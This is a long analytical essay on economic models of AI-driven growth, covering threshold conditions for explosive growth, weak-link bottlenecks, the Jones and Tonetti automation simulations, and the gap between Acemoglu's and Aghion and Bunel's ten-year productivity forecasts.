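The reply works well against anyone who treats missing signs as support for a coming take-off. It works less well against the weak-links theory as a whole, because that theory makes predictions about tasks, rather than national totals, that economists can check early. If the theory is right, a take-off requires that fewer and fewer tasks depend on people, until even the last ones that are hard to automate are done by AI. If AI stalled for many years on the same few tasks, that would be evidence against an approaching take-off, whatever happened to capital's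 share.

Sector data can show an acceleration before national totals do. Manufacturing, for example, was growing much faster than the rest of the economy before the industrial revolution noticeably affected GDP. But sector data also give more false alarms because, as Davidson points out, many small sectors grow quickly for a while without ever noticeably affecting the total.

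## A threshold for explosive growth and a six-year simulation

In Nordhaus's simulation, technology improves by 10 percent a year no matter how capable the economy's machines become. This leaves out the possibility that AI will improve the software and chips it runs on. Davidson and colleagues built a model around this feedback in May 2026 and derived a condition under which growth becomes faster than exponential, which they call "explosive."

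The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine cleverer than people could design still better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But an explosion might not follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. In their column on the result, Davidson and colleagues say that the intelligence explosion has become "a question of parameters".

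### Four routes back to more AI

The model treats AI as a stock of labor that the economy can build. The amount of AI labor depends on software efficiency, the computing power each dollar of chips provides, and the total dollar value of the chips. The economy invests part of its output in chips, so the total value of the chips grows with output.

Suppose AI labor rises by 1 percent. In each sector, AI does a fraction f of the tasks that workers used to do, and r stands for the returns to research. The extra AI labor then leads to more AI labor by four routes:

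- **Software research (S).** Research input rises by fS percent, so algorithms eventually become rS·fS percent more efficient. The same chips can then run that much more AI labor.
- **Chip research (H, for hardware).** In the same way, a dollar eventually buys rH·fH percent more computing power.
- **Production (Y).** Labor has a weight of 1−α in output and capital has α, so output rises by fY·(1−α) percent at first. The extra output pays for more machines and buildings, which multiplies the gain by 1/(1−α), as in Trammell and Korinek's derivation. The two factors cancel, and the economy ends up with fY percent more output and fY percent more chips.
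- **General research (A).** Technology in the rest of the economy improves by rA·fA percent. More machines multiply this gain too, so output and spending on chips rise by rA·fA/(1−α) percent.

Growth keeps accelerating if the four routes together return more than the 1 percent that went in:

fY + rS·fS + rH·fH + rA·fA/(1−α) > 1

If the sum is below one, each round of feedback is smaller than the last. The software and chip terms make up what Davidson and colleagues call the technological feedback loop. The other two terms belong to the economic loop, in which higher output funds more research and more computing.

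A simple sum is enough here because every route passes through the same stock of AI labor. The general theory covers networks in which research in any field can help any other field. Cunningham and colleagues explain that it uses a table of how strongly each stock speeds up the growth of every other stock, and that growth accelerates if the table's largest eigenvalue is above one. This eigenvalue replaces the sum as the measure of how strongly the whole network feeds back on itself.

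The condition doesn't include the investment rate or the current growth rate. An economy that spends 2 percent of its output on chips has twice as many as one that spends 1 percent, but in both, 1 percent more output pays for 1 percent more chips. This makes the condition easy to apply, but it also means the condition alone can't give a date for explosive growth.

### Where the 13 percent comes from

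Davidson and colleagues set the returns to research at about 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for general research, and labor's share of income at 0.6. The multiplier on general research is then 0.32/0.6, or 0.53. If AI does the same fraction f of tasks in every sector, the condition becomes

f × (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.53) > 1

so f has to exceed 1/7.53, or about 13 percent. Chips provide two thirds of the total. If AI automates only software and chip research, the threshold is 1/6, or 17 percent. For software research alone it is about 100 percent, and if rS is exactly 1, even full automation only reaches the threshold without crossing it.

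The same arithmetic reproduces two results from simpler models. Automating all general research and nothing else gives a sum of 0.53. This roughly matches earlier models that treated all research as one sector, in which automating research looked insufficient because the feedback loop was only about half as strong as explosive growth requires. Automating all production and nothing else gives a sum of exactly 1, which means steady exponential growth, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's model of an economy with AI workers but no technical progress.

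In this kind of model, tasks are weighted by their share of spending, so the 13 percent threshold is not a count of the tasks in which somebody uses AI. At the threshold, AI labor would account for 13 percent of everything paid for labor, or about 8 percent of all income. AI is still some way below that. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had affected neither productivity nor employment at their firms over the previous three years.

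The threshold depends far more on some inputs than on others. Davidson and colleagues cite other estimates of software returns, from 1.2 to 1.8. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of that range, then for two lower values of chip returns, which are illustrative rather than estimated.

| Returns to research | All sectors equally | Software and chips | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
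| Software 1, chips 5 | 13% | 17% | about 100% |
| Software 1.2, chips 5 | 13% | 16% | 83% |
| Software 1.8, chips 5 | 12% | 15% | 56% |
| Software 1, chips 2.5 | 20% | 29% | about 100% |
| Software 1, chips 1 | 28% | 50% | about 100% |

Software returns determine whether AI research could set off an acceleration by itself, but they hardly affect the 13 percent threshold, which depends mainly on returns to chip research. The estimate of 5 for those returns comes from dividing the historical growth in chip density, about 35 percent a year, by the growth in research effort, about 7 percent. As Trammell and Korinek noted, this is right only if the chip industry did not benefit from progress elsewhere. If half of the gains came from better materials, optics and software developed by others, the true return would be 2.5 and the threshold 20 percent.

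Davidson and colleagues also exaggerate the importance of chips in the column, where they write that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. The coefficients for the two in the condition are 5 and 1, so the ratio is five. Ten is about right for comparing hardware research with general research.

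### How well anyone knows the software number

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate software returns at about 1, in a September 2026 paper that shares an author with the May paper and builds on its model. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. This method is valid if progress has been steady, which it roughly has.

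Neither growth rate is well measured. The collected estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold a year for the initial training of small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. One estimate for the initial training of the largest models is 2.5-fold. If research inputs triple each year, the returns are 0.8 on the 2.5-fold estimate and 2.1 on the tenfold one. With returns of 0.8, progress would slow down even if the AI industry had replaced all of its software researchers, unless chips or the wider economy helped. Replacing only about half of them would be enough to prevent a slowdown if the returns were 2.1.

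Research inputs may also be growing faster than they used to. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools had risen 100-fold in six months. If this has made total inputs grow faster without speeding up progress, the returns are lower than 1. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out of their calculation because nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on each input.

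They also assume returns of 1 in deriving their 15 percent threshold for the software loop. A 1 percent gain in software efficiency raises their measure of capabilities by about 6.5 percent, so the threshold is 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. They estimate that the actual figure is 9 percent, which puts the loop at roughly 0.6 of the required strength, and add that it has been rising.

If 0.6 replaces rS·fS in Davidson and colleagues' condition, the other three terms have to supply 0.4, which takes only about 6 percent automation in production, chip research and general research. Both inputs are rough, so this calculation does not measure how close the economy is to the threshold. It does show that an economy can cross the overall threshold while its software loop is well short of its own, mostly because of the value of 5 for chips.

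### From a condition to six years

To get dates, Davidson and colleagues have to add inputs that the threshold condition leaves out. They choose a starting growth rate for each technology, based on recent trends in AI, and the shares of output that go to investment. They also assume that automation happens in a single jump, after which the automation share stays fixed. The table lists their results beside the sum from the threshold condition.

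| Automation after the jump | Sum in the condition | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in every sector | 0.75 | No singularity, but output ends up doubling every year |
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | Singularity after 16 years |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | Singularity after 9 years |
| 100% in software, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | Singularity within 6 years |

(The paper's running text attaches the 9 years to 15 percent automation and the 16 years to 20 percent. The note to its figure has them as here, which must be right, since more automation cannot delay the singularity in this model.)

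Automating 20 percent of every sector produces stronger total feedback than automating all of software and little else, yet it takes at least three years longer to reach a singularity. This is probably because the feedback loops run at different speeds. Software efficiency has been tripling every year, while an economy takes much longer to turn extra output into factories and research. Cunningham and colleagues concentrate on the software loop partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. The threshold condition includes the strength of each loop but not its speed, so it doesn't determine even the order in which these scenarios reach a singularity.

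The starting growth rates affect the dates as much as anything in the threshold condition does. If every starting rate were half as high, the terms in the condition would not change, but the economy would follow the same path at half the speed, and 6, 9 and 16 years would become 12, 18 and 32. Davidson and colleagues run a version with slower starting growth in an appendix, and the dates move later. The recent trends that the simulation extends are exceptional. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to figures that Davidson and colleagues cite in the column, and that pace reflects a surge of investment as well as better chips.

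The effect of assuming a single jump in automation is harder to judge. The jump brings the singularity closer than a gradual spread of AI to the same level would, because the economy gets the full benefit on the first day. But holding the automation share fixed afterwards delays the singularity, since an economy with rapidly improving AI would presumably automate more. The six years start from the jump, so a calendar date also requires a forecast of when AI will do all software research and 5 percent of everything else, which the model does not provide.

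In the column, Davidson and colleagues call the six-year result "illustrative" and "back-of-the-envelope", and note that it omits bottlenecks. The abstract of the working paper is easier to misread. It reports the six-year singularity and then adds that bottlenecks "do not overturn the result" if automation advances fast enough. This means that the acceleration can still happen despite bottlenecks, but not that it would still lead to a singularity in six years.

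### Doubling every year below the threshold

In the first row of the table, at 10 percent automation, the sum is 0.75, so the economy is below the threshold and never reaches a singularity. Surprisingly, its output still ends up doubling every year. That growth rate of 100 percent is more than three times the 30 percent that counts as explosive growth and about thirty times the recent rate for the world economy.

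This can happen because feedback that is too weak to sustain itself still amplifies growth from other sources. With a sum of 0.75, an extra 1 percent of AI labor leads to another 0.75 percent, then another 0.57 percent, and so on, until the total is about 4 percent. The loops therefore quadruple the effect of any outside increase in AI labor, and the simulation begins with AI already improving very fast. The multiplier is 10 at 12 percent automation and almost 50 at 13 percent, just under the exact threshold. Even automating 8 percent of tasks is enough to double growth on the balanced growth path in Davidson and colleagues' calibration.

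Crossing the 13.3 percent threshold therefore causes no abrupt change in the economy. Just above it, growth keeps accelerating instead of settling at an enormous steady rate as it does just below, but output may take many decades to diverge, according to the column. A person could easily see more growth in a lifetime at 10 percent automation with fast-improving AI than at 14 percent with slow-improving AI. For predicting growth over the next few decades, the distance from the threshold and the starting speed are more informative than which side of the threshold the economy is on.

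This makes 13 percent somewhat less important as a number to watch for, but it also makes the result less dependent on the exact threshold. Even if the true threshold is 20 or 30 percent, AI's effect on growth at 13 percent would not necessarily be small.

### When human tasks hold back the rest

All of these numbers depend on an assumed elasticity of substitution of exactly one between AI tasks and human tasks. With that elasticity, 1 percent more AI labor always raises a sector's total labor input by f percent, even when AI labor is a million times more plentiful than human labor. If the elasticity is below one, the human tasks become bottlenecks and the effect shrinks as AI labor grows. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening" and consider it an important part of the economics of AI.

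The standard formula for a constant elasticity shows how quickly the effect shrinks. Let σ be the elasticity and w the weight of AI labor, meaning the percentage by which labor input rises when AI labor rises by 1 percent. Then

w/(1−w) = [f/(1−f)]^(1/σ) × [human labor/AI labor]^((1−σ)/σ)

If σ is 1, the second bracket drops out and w equals f. Otherwise w replaces f in the threshold condition, and w falls whenever AI labor grows faster than human labor while f stays the same.

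The table starts from a sector where AI does 20 percent of the tasks, with as much labor per task as people put into theirs, and σ is 0.5. The middle column shows AI's weight as AI labor grows and the share of tasks automated stays fixed. The right-hand column shows the share of tasks that would have to be automated to keep the weight at 20 percent.

| AI labor multiplied by | AI's weight if it still does 20% of tasks | Automation share that keeps the weight at 20% |
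|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 44% |
| 100 | 0.25% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 0.0025% | 96% |

An economy with 20 percent automation in every sector would start above the 13 percent threshold but be far below it by the time AI labor had grown tenfold. With weak links, an economy with any fixed automation share below 100 percent eventually falls below the threshold, so no such share is enough for a singularity.

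What matters instead is the speed of automation. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still accelerate without limit if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. In the formula above, AI's weight holds up as long as

growth rate of f/(1−f) ≥ (1−σ) × (growth rate of AI labor − growth rate of human labor)

Here f/(1−f) is the ratio of tasks that AI does to tasks that people still do. This ratio has to grow at least as fast as AI labor grows relative to human labor, scaled down by how easily one task can substitute for another. If σ is 1, the right-hand side is zero and automation can stop. If σ is 0, tasks cannot replace each other at all, and the requirement is not scaled down. The weights also have to be large enough to satisfy the original condition, since keeping a weight steady at 2 percent would achieve little.

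The requirement gets harder to meet as growth accelerates. On a hyperbolic path the growth rate of AI labor rises without limit, so automation has to speed up too, and the last human task has to be automated by the singularity date. This agrees with Aghion and colleagues' finding that growth with weak links does not explode until machines can do everything. The speed of automation is an input to the model, so the model gives no reason to expect automation to keep to this schedule. The last tasks left to automate are also likely to be the hardest for AI.

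Automating a fixed share of tasks, short of 100 percent, can still allow a great deal of growth. With σ at 0.5 and unlimited AI labor on the automated tasks, a workforce concentrated on the last 1 percent of tasks is worth 10,000 times its original size. At 90 percent automation the ceiling is 100 times, and at 20 percent it is only about 1.6 times. Weak links therefore count most against the claim that a modest amount of automation would be enough for explosive growth.

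They also considerably weaken the six-year scenario. Its sum of 1.33 consists of 1 from software research, where no human tasks remain, and 0.33 from the 5 percent automation everywhere else. If σ is 0.5 and AI labor grows tenfold without further automation, the 0.33 falls to about 0.03. Whether growth keeps accelerating then depends almost entirely on whether software returns exceed 1, and estimates fall on both sides of that value.

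Even fully automated software research could have a weak link, because AI researchers also need chips for experiments. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If more AI researchers cannot make up for a shortage of computing power, the software loop slows to the pace at which the industry can add chips. Economists' attempts to measure how well researchers and computing power substitute for each other in AI research have been inconclusive.

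Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar problem within the software itself. If training a model involves two processes that each add to the total compute, and AI is good at improving only one, progress is rapid while that process uses much of the compute, then stalls when the other uses nearly all the remaining compute. Some components are also close to their limits. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in efficiency.

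### One kind of AI labor, working in parallel

Davidson and colleagues' model has a single stock of AI labor, so an advance in software improves AI equally at chip design, medicine, plumbing and writing AI software. Cunningham and colleagues separate the abilities that help AI research from those that help the rest of the economy. They argue that AI research offers many tasks with quick, reliable tests of success, and that AI may improve much faster on these than on work where results are slow or hard to judge. Software progress could then accelerate without economic output accelerating too. They expect some spillover between the two kinds of ability, and a large enough spillover would make the two models give similar results, but the six-year simulation assumes complete spillover from the first day.

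A separate doubt is how many researchers can usefully work at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that growth models leave out this limit. They allow for some duplication between researchers, but still assume that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI and one of Cunningham's co-authors, gives the example of a robot factory. Its productivity would not double in ten minutes however many engineers joined the team today, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, and some of those steps have to wait for others.

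Trammell answers by adding a second input to research, the tools and methods that let people or machines divide up work and combine the results. Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means of coordinating them. If coordination improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual threshold conditions still apply. If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, fully automating research may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate.

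Trammell accepts that AI researchers should be far easier to coordinate than people, since a new copy starts with everything the others know and can read their results at once. He expects a large jump in how much research can run in parallel when machines take over, and he thinks automating research will probably still produce an explosion. But that jump would happen only once, and a singularity requires the limit on parallel research to keep rising. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so the millionth copy may add very little.

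This adds another parameter to the threshold, one that could work for or against explosive growth. It is a bigger problem for the forecast dates, because growth in the simulations is fast due to a rapidly growing population of AI researchers, and any limit on using them all at once can only delay the singularity. Hardly anyone has tried to measure this limit. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and a fixed amount of time. The point at which extra agents stopped helping would show where the limit is now, and repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast it changes.

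## Slow acceleration in the Jones and Tonetti model

Growth with weak links depends on the speed of automation, which Davidson and colleagues treat as an input. Jones and Tonetti, two economists at Stanford, estimate that speed from American history and then use their model to calculate how it changes. In the March 2026 version of *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, growth rises to only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of past automation. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060. Jones and Tonetti warn on the title page that "the numbers may change", and several already have.

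### Seventy years of automation, dated by ChatGPT

Jones and Tonetti use the standard task model, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks. Firms assign each task to machines or people, whichever is cheaper. To measure how much automation has contributed to growth, Jones and Tonetti needed the fraction of tasks that machines did in each decade, which no statistical agency records.

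Jones and Tonetti got their automation figures from ChatGPT. For each sector, they asked its Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do, such as installing windshields. They then asked how far firms had automated each task at ten-year intervals. The prompt they published for the car industry still contains an instruction about "the fraction of farms". For American private business as a whole, the automation share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

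The rest is arithmetic on official statistics:

1. Between 1950 and 2023, output grew as if each worker had become 2.3 percent more effective every year.
2. Automation by itself accounts for about 2.4 points of that, or 1.7/(1 − 0.3), because people concentrate on the tasks that remain.
3. This leaves −0.1 percent a year for people getting better at their tasks and for every other source of progress.
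4. TFP still grew by 1.2 percent a year, so the growth must have come from better machines. Capital earned only 35 percent of income, so machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people.

The 3.6 figure is a minimum if firms tend to automate the tasks where labor is most expensive. The gap is at least 3 points in every sector that Jones and Tonetti studied.

Automating a task brings no immediate gain, because a firm switches when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while the existing machines improved as they did, the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth. Machines would have become much better at a third of the tasks, but the other two thirds would have limited overall growth.

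These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's dates. If the true automation rate were half as high, the minimum gap for private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the 87 percent would fall to almost nothing. The rate would be half as high if machines did 64 percent of tasks in 2023 instead of 81 percent, and two historians could differ by that much over what counts as automated. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and do not yet have a margin of error for it. The sign of the gap is less sensitive to the rate than its size is, since the gap stays positive in five of their six sectors at the halved rate.

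### What unlimited software would be worth

Suppose AI made software free and unlimited tomorrow. Software is about 2 percent of American GDP. In the model, if tasks with a share s of GDP become unlimited and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0.5 the exponent is 1, so output is multiplied by 1/0.98 and the economy is 2 percent richer. The table applies the formula to other elasticities, and to a bolder case in which AI does all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP.

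| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 0.9 | 20% | about 3,700% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

The software figure is small for any elasticity well below one, but the figure for cognitive work depends so much on the elasticity that it is of little use as a prediction.

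Jones and Tonetti have decent evidence that the elasticity is below one. Computing power has become far more abundant, yet the share of business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computers substituted easily for other things, that share would have risen. The choice of 0.3 is less certain. One large review of estimates for capital and labor finds an average of 0.3, while other recent studies find 0.4 to 0.7. Those estimates should be too high for individual tasks, because they include the effect of firms automating more when labor gets expensive.

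The calculation also covers only a one-time rise in the level of output, and it leaves out any help that free software would give to research or to automating other work. Still, if the 19 percent gain from cognitive work arrived over a decade, it would add about 1.8 percentage points to growth each year, nearly doubling the historical rate.

### Two runs of the same model

In their simulations, Jones and Tonetti add the feedback from output to research. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, and new ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, which speeds up automation. Returns to research are one third, the estimate from Bloom and colleagues.

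The two runs differ mainly in how much each new idea improves machines. One run matches the record of private business, and the other matches the record of the computer industry, where machines have improved much faster relative to people.

| | AI continues past patterns | Whole economy like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
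| Remaining tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth of income per person in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth of income per person in 2040 | 2.2% | 9.6% |
| Income in 2040, compared with steady 2% growth | 3% higher | 2.4 times as high |
| Strength of the feedback (threshold: 1) | 0.95 | 2.06 |

(The 2.5 percent by 2075 is from the introduction. On the paper's own chart, growth seems to reach 2.5 percent around 2060 and 2.9 percent around 2080, which fits the simulated incomes better. It is slow either way.)

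The last row is a threshold condition. Above 1, growth is hyperbolic, which Jones and Tonetti call explosive. Below 1, it settles at a steady rate. They give a rough formula that links the index to the automation rate x, in percent a year:

index ≈ (0.5 + 1.43x)/3

The 0.5 is the annual rate at which people improve at their tasks, which Jones and Tonetti chose "via introspection". The 3 is the starting growth rate of total output. The index reaches 1 when x is 1.75 percent. ChatGPT's estimate of x for private business is 1.7 percent, which is too close to that threshold to say with confidence which side private business is on.

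As with the 1960 equation, being slightly above or below the threshold makes little difference for a long time. At 0.95, growth eventually settles at 19 percent a year, but this takes centuries and happens only because the model's population grows by 1 percent a year forever.

Long-run growth also depends on whether machines can eventually do the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti run each simulation three ways: with 3 percent of tasks that machines can never do, with a human share that shrinks towards zero, and with full automation at some finite date. In the private-business run, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years, so people alive today are unlikely to see growth statistics that could tell them apart. After those 75 years, growth falls towards 0.5 percent in the first case and becomes infinite in the third.

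The simulation reaches infinite income in 2060, but it starts in 2020 with income per person already growing by 4.2 percent a year, a jump that the American economy did not make. The result is better read as a wait of about 40 years from when the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, if it ever does. That is slow for such strong feedback. The simple formula for a hyperbolic curve, 1/(1.06 × 0.042), gives 23 years, and Jones and Tonetti attribute the rest of the wait to weak links.

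### What changed between drafts

Jones and Tonetti finished an earlier version in January, and its abstract circulated in February. In May, Jones presented new runs in a talk at Stanford. Comparing the three gives limited evidence about which results persist.

| | January draft | March draft | May slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution | 0.5 | 0.3 | not given |
| Machines improve faster than people by at least | 5 points | 3 points | not given |
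| Strength of the feedback | 1.40 | 0.95 | not given |
| Past patterns: income above trend in 2040 | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Past patterns: income above trend in 2060 | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Computer industry: growth in 2040 | no such run | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Computer industry: income in 2050, relative to trend | no such run | 7.4 times | 23.5 times |

The drop from 5 points to 3 came from Jones and Tonetti lowering the elasticity, not from new data. When they restored the value of 0.5 as a check in March, the January figures returned. The choice of elasticity also explains an odd result in their January slides, *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti 2026), where halting automation in 1950 would have eliminated 134 percent of productivity growth, meaning that productivity would have fallen.

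The growth regime also changed. In January, income became infinite even in the central case, after about 178 years by the simple formula. In March, the central case no longer had a singularity. *Past Automation and Future*, Balsinde's summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, reports that AI may deliver explosive growth "but with a 75-year delay". Within seven weeks, that description no longer fit the central case.

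Meanwhile the forecasts for 2040 and 2060 hardly moved. This may seem surprising, since a regime sounds like a more basic result than a dated number. But the slow runs all begin close to today's growth rate and change gradually, so their first few decades can't differ much. The fast run can vary much more, and its forecast of 2050 income relative to trend tripled between March and May.

Several conclusions were the same in every draft: machines have improved faster than people, most past productivity growth came from moving tasks to machines, and growth will accelerate for decades, though slowly if automation continues as before. But the drafts all use the same model, the same statistics and the same dates from ChatGPT, so their agreement is no evidence that any of these is right.

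### The dispute over the speed of automation

The stable numbers for 2040 are also sensitive to how much AI raises research productivity. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti tried a one-time rise of 25 percent, beyond what past automation delivered. They admit the figure is arbitrary, but with it, income in 2040 was 22 percent above trend instead of 4 percent.

Dominic Coey makes a similar complaint in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a response to the January draft. He accepts Jones and Tonetti's paper as a measurement of the past but sees nothing in it specific to AI. The model's parameters come from decades of data, he argues, while the most important evidence about AI is from the last three to five years. Innovation in the model improves machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern, although companies have every reason to aim it at the bottlenecks. The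 model also does not separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI in the model cannot specifically speed up its own improvement.

Coey also doubts that AI will leave the research process unchanged. Because the index is proportional to the returns to research, a small rise in those returns, from 0.33 to 0.36, would move the March economy across the threshold. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model with them.

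His proposal to add digital workers seems to me*less* damaging than the others.

The model already counts an AI that can do a whole task as a machine doing that task, but it has no way for AI to become capable of a great many tasks at once.

Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak at the Manifest conference, expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest run, and thinks Jones's model would also produce that result with different inputs. The main disagreement is over when machines will do the remaining human work. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will still be rewiring renovated buildings and calming patients with dementia for several decades. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any such task that growth requires, mainly because the blogger expects robots to learn as generally as software does now.

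By ChatGPT's figures, people did 19 percent of tasks in 2023. For that share to fall to 1 percent by 2030, machines would have to take over about a third of the remaining tasks every year, roughly ten times the pace in the fastest sectors that Jones and Tonetti measured. Rapid progress on cognitive benchmarks makes such a break with the past plausible, but extending that progress to physical work is the least supported part of the argument. Bayesian Investor also claims that the elasticity stops mattering once human labor is no longer the weak link. That is true only if nothing else is scarce. If energy becomes the bottleneck, as the blogger expects, the elasticity matters as much as before.

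Jones answers the general objection in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, summer 2026). Electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers transformed life, and many also automated parts of research, yet American growth stayed near 2 percent a year for 150 years. Perhaps each was needed just to keep growth from slowing. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive, because the user still has to decide what to calculate.

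This is a good reply to anyone who infers fast growth from fast progress in one technology, but a weaker one to Coey and Bayesian Investor, who argue that AI, unlike every earlier technology, may not stay confined to some of the tasks. Jones does not rule that out. He treats both drastic acceleration and "business as usual" as possible, and calls his own perspective "inherently speculative", in a passage that Kling (2026) quotes in *AI Links, 8/21/2026*. In the May slides, he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also warns that weak links delay the benefits of AI but not the harms, since damage to a single link can break the chain.

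Some readers have turned this into a firmer forecast. In Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), the journal's managing editor finds "strong reasons to believe" the claim in the title. Jones's evidence supports this forecast only if machines keep taking over the remaining tasks at about the old pace. His main example of a slow last step is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after driverless vehicles completed a desert race in 2005. The data used to estimate the old pace end between 2017 and 2023, which is too early to show whether AI has changed it.

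## Two ten-year productivity forecasts from one formula

Two papers forecast AI's effect on productivity over ten years without simulating a growth path. *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, by MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2024), forecast that AI would raise American TFP by at most 0.66 percent in total over the decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. *AI and Growth*, by Philippe Aghion (a co-author of the weak-links model) and Bunel (2024), forecast 0.68 points a year. Both papers multiply the same four quantities, so the tenfold gap must come from the values they use for them.

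### Why the formula works for small changes

The formula is

TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those where AI is profitable × labor cost saving × labor's share of costs

The first two terms give the share of the economy that AI affects, and the last two give the total cost saving there. If AI cuts labor costs by 27 percent and labor makes up 53.5 percent of costs, total costs fall by 14.4 percent.

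The formula applies a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. In an efficient, competitive economy, a small improvement in one activity raises TFP by the size of the improvement times the activity's share of GDP. If call centers make up 1 percent of GDP and their costs fall by 10 percent, TFP rises by 0.1 percent. Where the few spare workers go hardly affects total output, because in such an economy a worker adds about as much value in one job as in the next.

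For small changes, the elasticity of substitution hardly matters either. The table shows this with Jones and Tonetti's example of software, which is 2 percent of GDP. It gives the rise in total output when only the amount of software grows.

| Software multiplied by | Elasticity 0.5 | Hulten's formula | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.18% | 0.19% | 0.20% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 15% | 160% |

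Hulten's formula holds each activity's share of GDP constant, which is right for large changes only if the elasticity is exactly one. The three columns are nearly equal with 10 percent more software, but with a thousand times more, the result depends almost entirely on the elasticity.

The gains in these two forecasts are small enough that the approximation introduces little error. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) built a full model around the same formula in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, written for the research institute of the AI company Anthropic. In their most extreme scenario, the formula gives a TFP gain of 14.4 percent and the full model 13.4 percent.

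However, the formula cannot show a change of growth regime, whatever the inputs, because it converts one improvement into one rise in the level of productivity, with no feedback from higher output to more machines or more research. If AI could profitably do every task and eliminated all labor costs, which are 57 percent of total costs, the formula would give a TFP gain of 57 percent. That is 4.6 percent a year for ten years, with no further gain afterward. Aghion and Bunel likewise expect this boost to end once the whole economy has adopted AI.

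Acemoglu's underlying model includes the feedback from output to machines and could produce infinite output, but he assumes an inequality that prevents this. He also leaves out AI's effect on science, because large advances of that kind "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame". Because he excluded explosive growth before doing the calculation, his forecast is not evidence against it.

### The two calculations, line by line

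MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online comparison from November 2026, lists the inputs side by side. The last column here shows what Acemoglu's ten-year total would be if he used Aghion and Bunel's value for that input alone.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's total with their value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
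| Share of those where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Labor cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labor's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | **10** | |

Acemoglu estimates that AI will affect 4.6 percent of the economy and save 14.4 percent of costs there. Aghion and Bunel put these figures at 30 percent and 23 percent. Exposure explains more of the gap between the forecasts than any other factor, nearly half on a logarithmic scale. Exposure and profitability together make the affected share of the economy 6.5 times larger in Aghion and Bunel's forecast, so the dispute is mostly about how much of the economy AI will reach, and much less about how useful it is where people use it.

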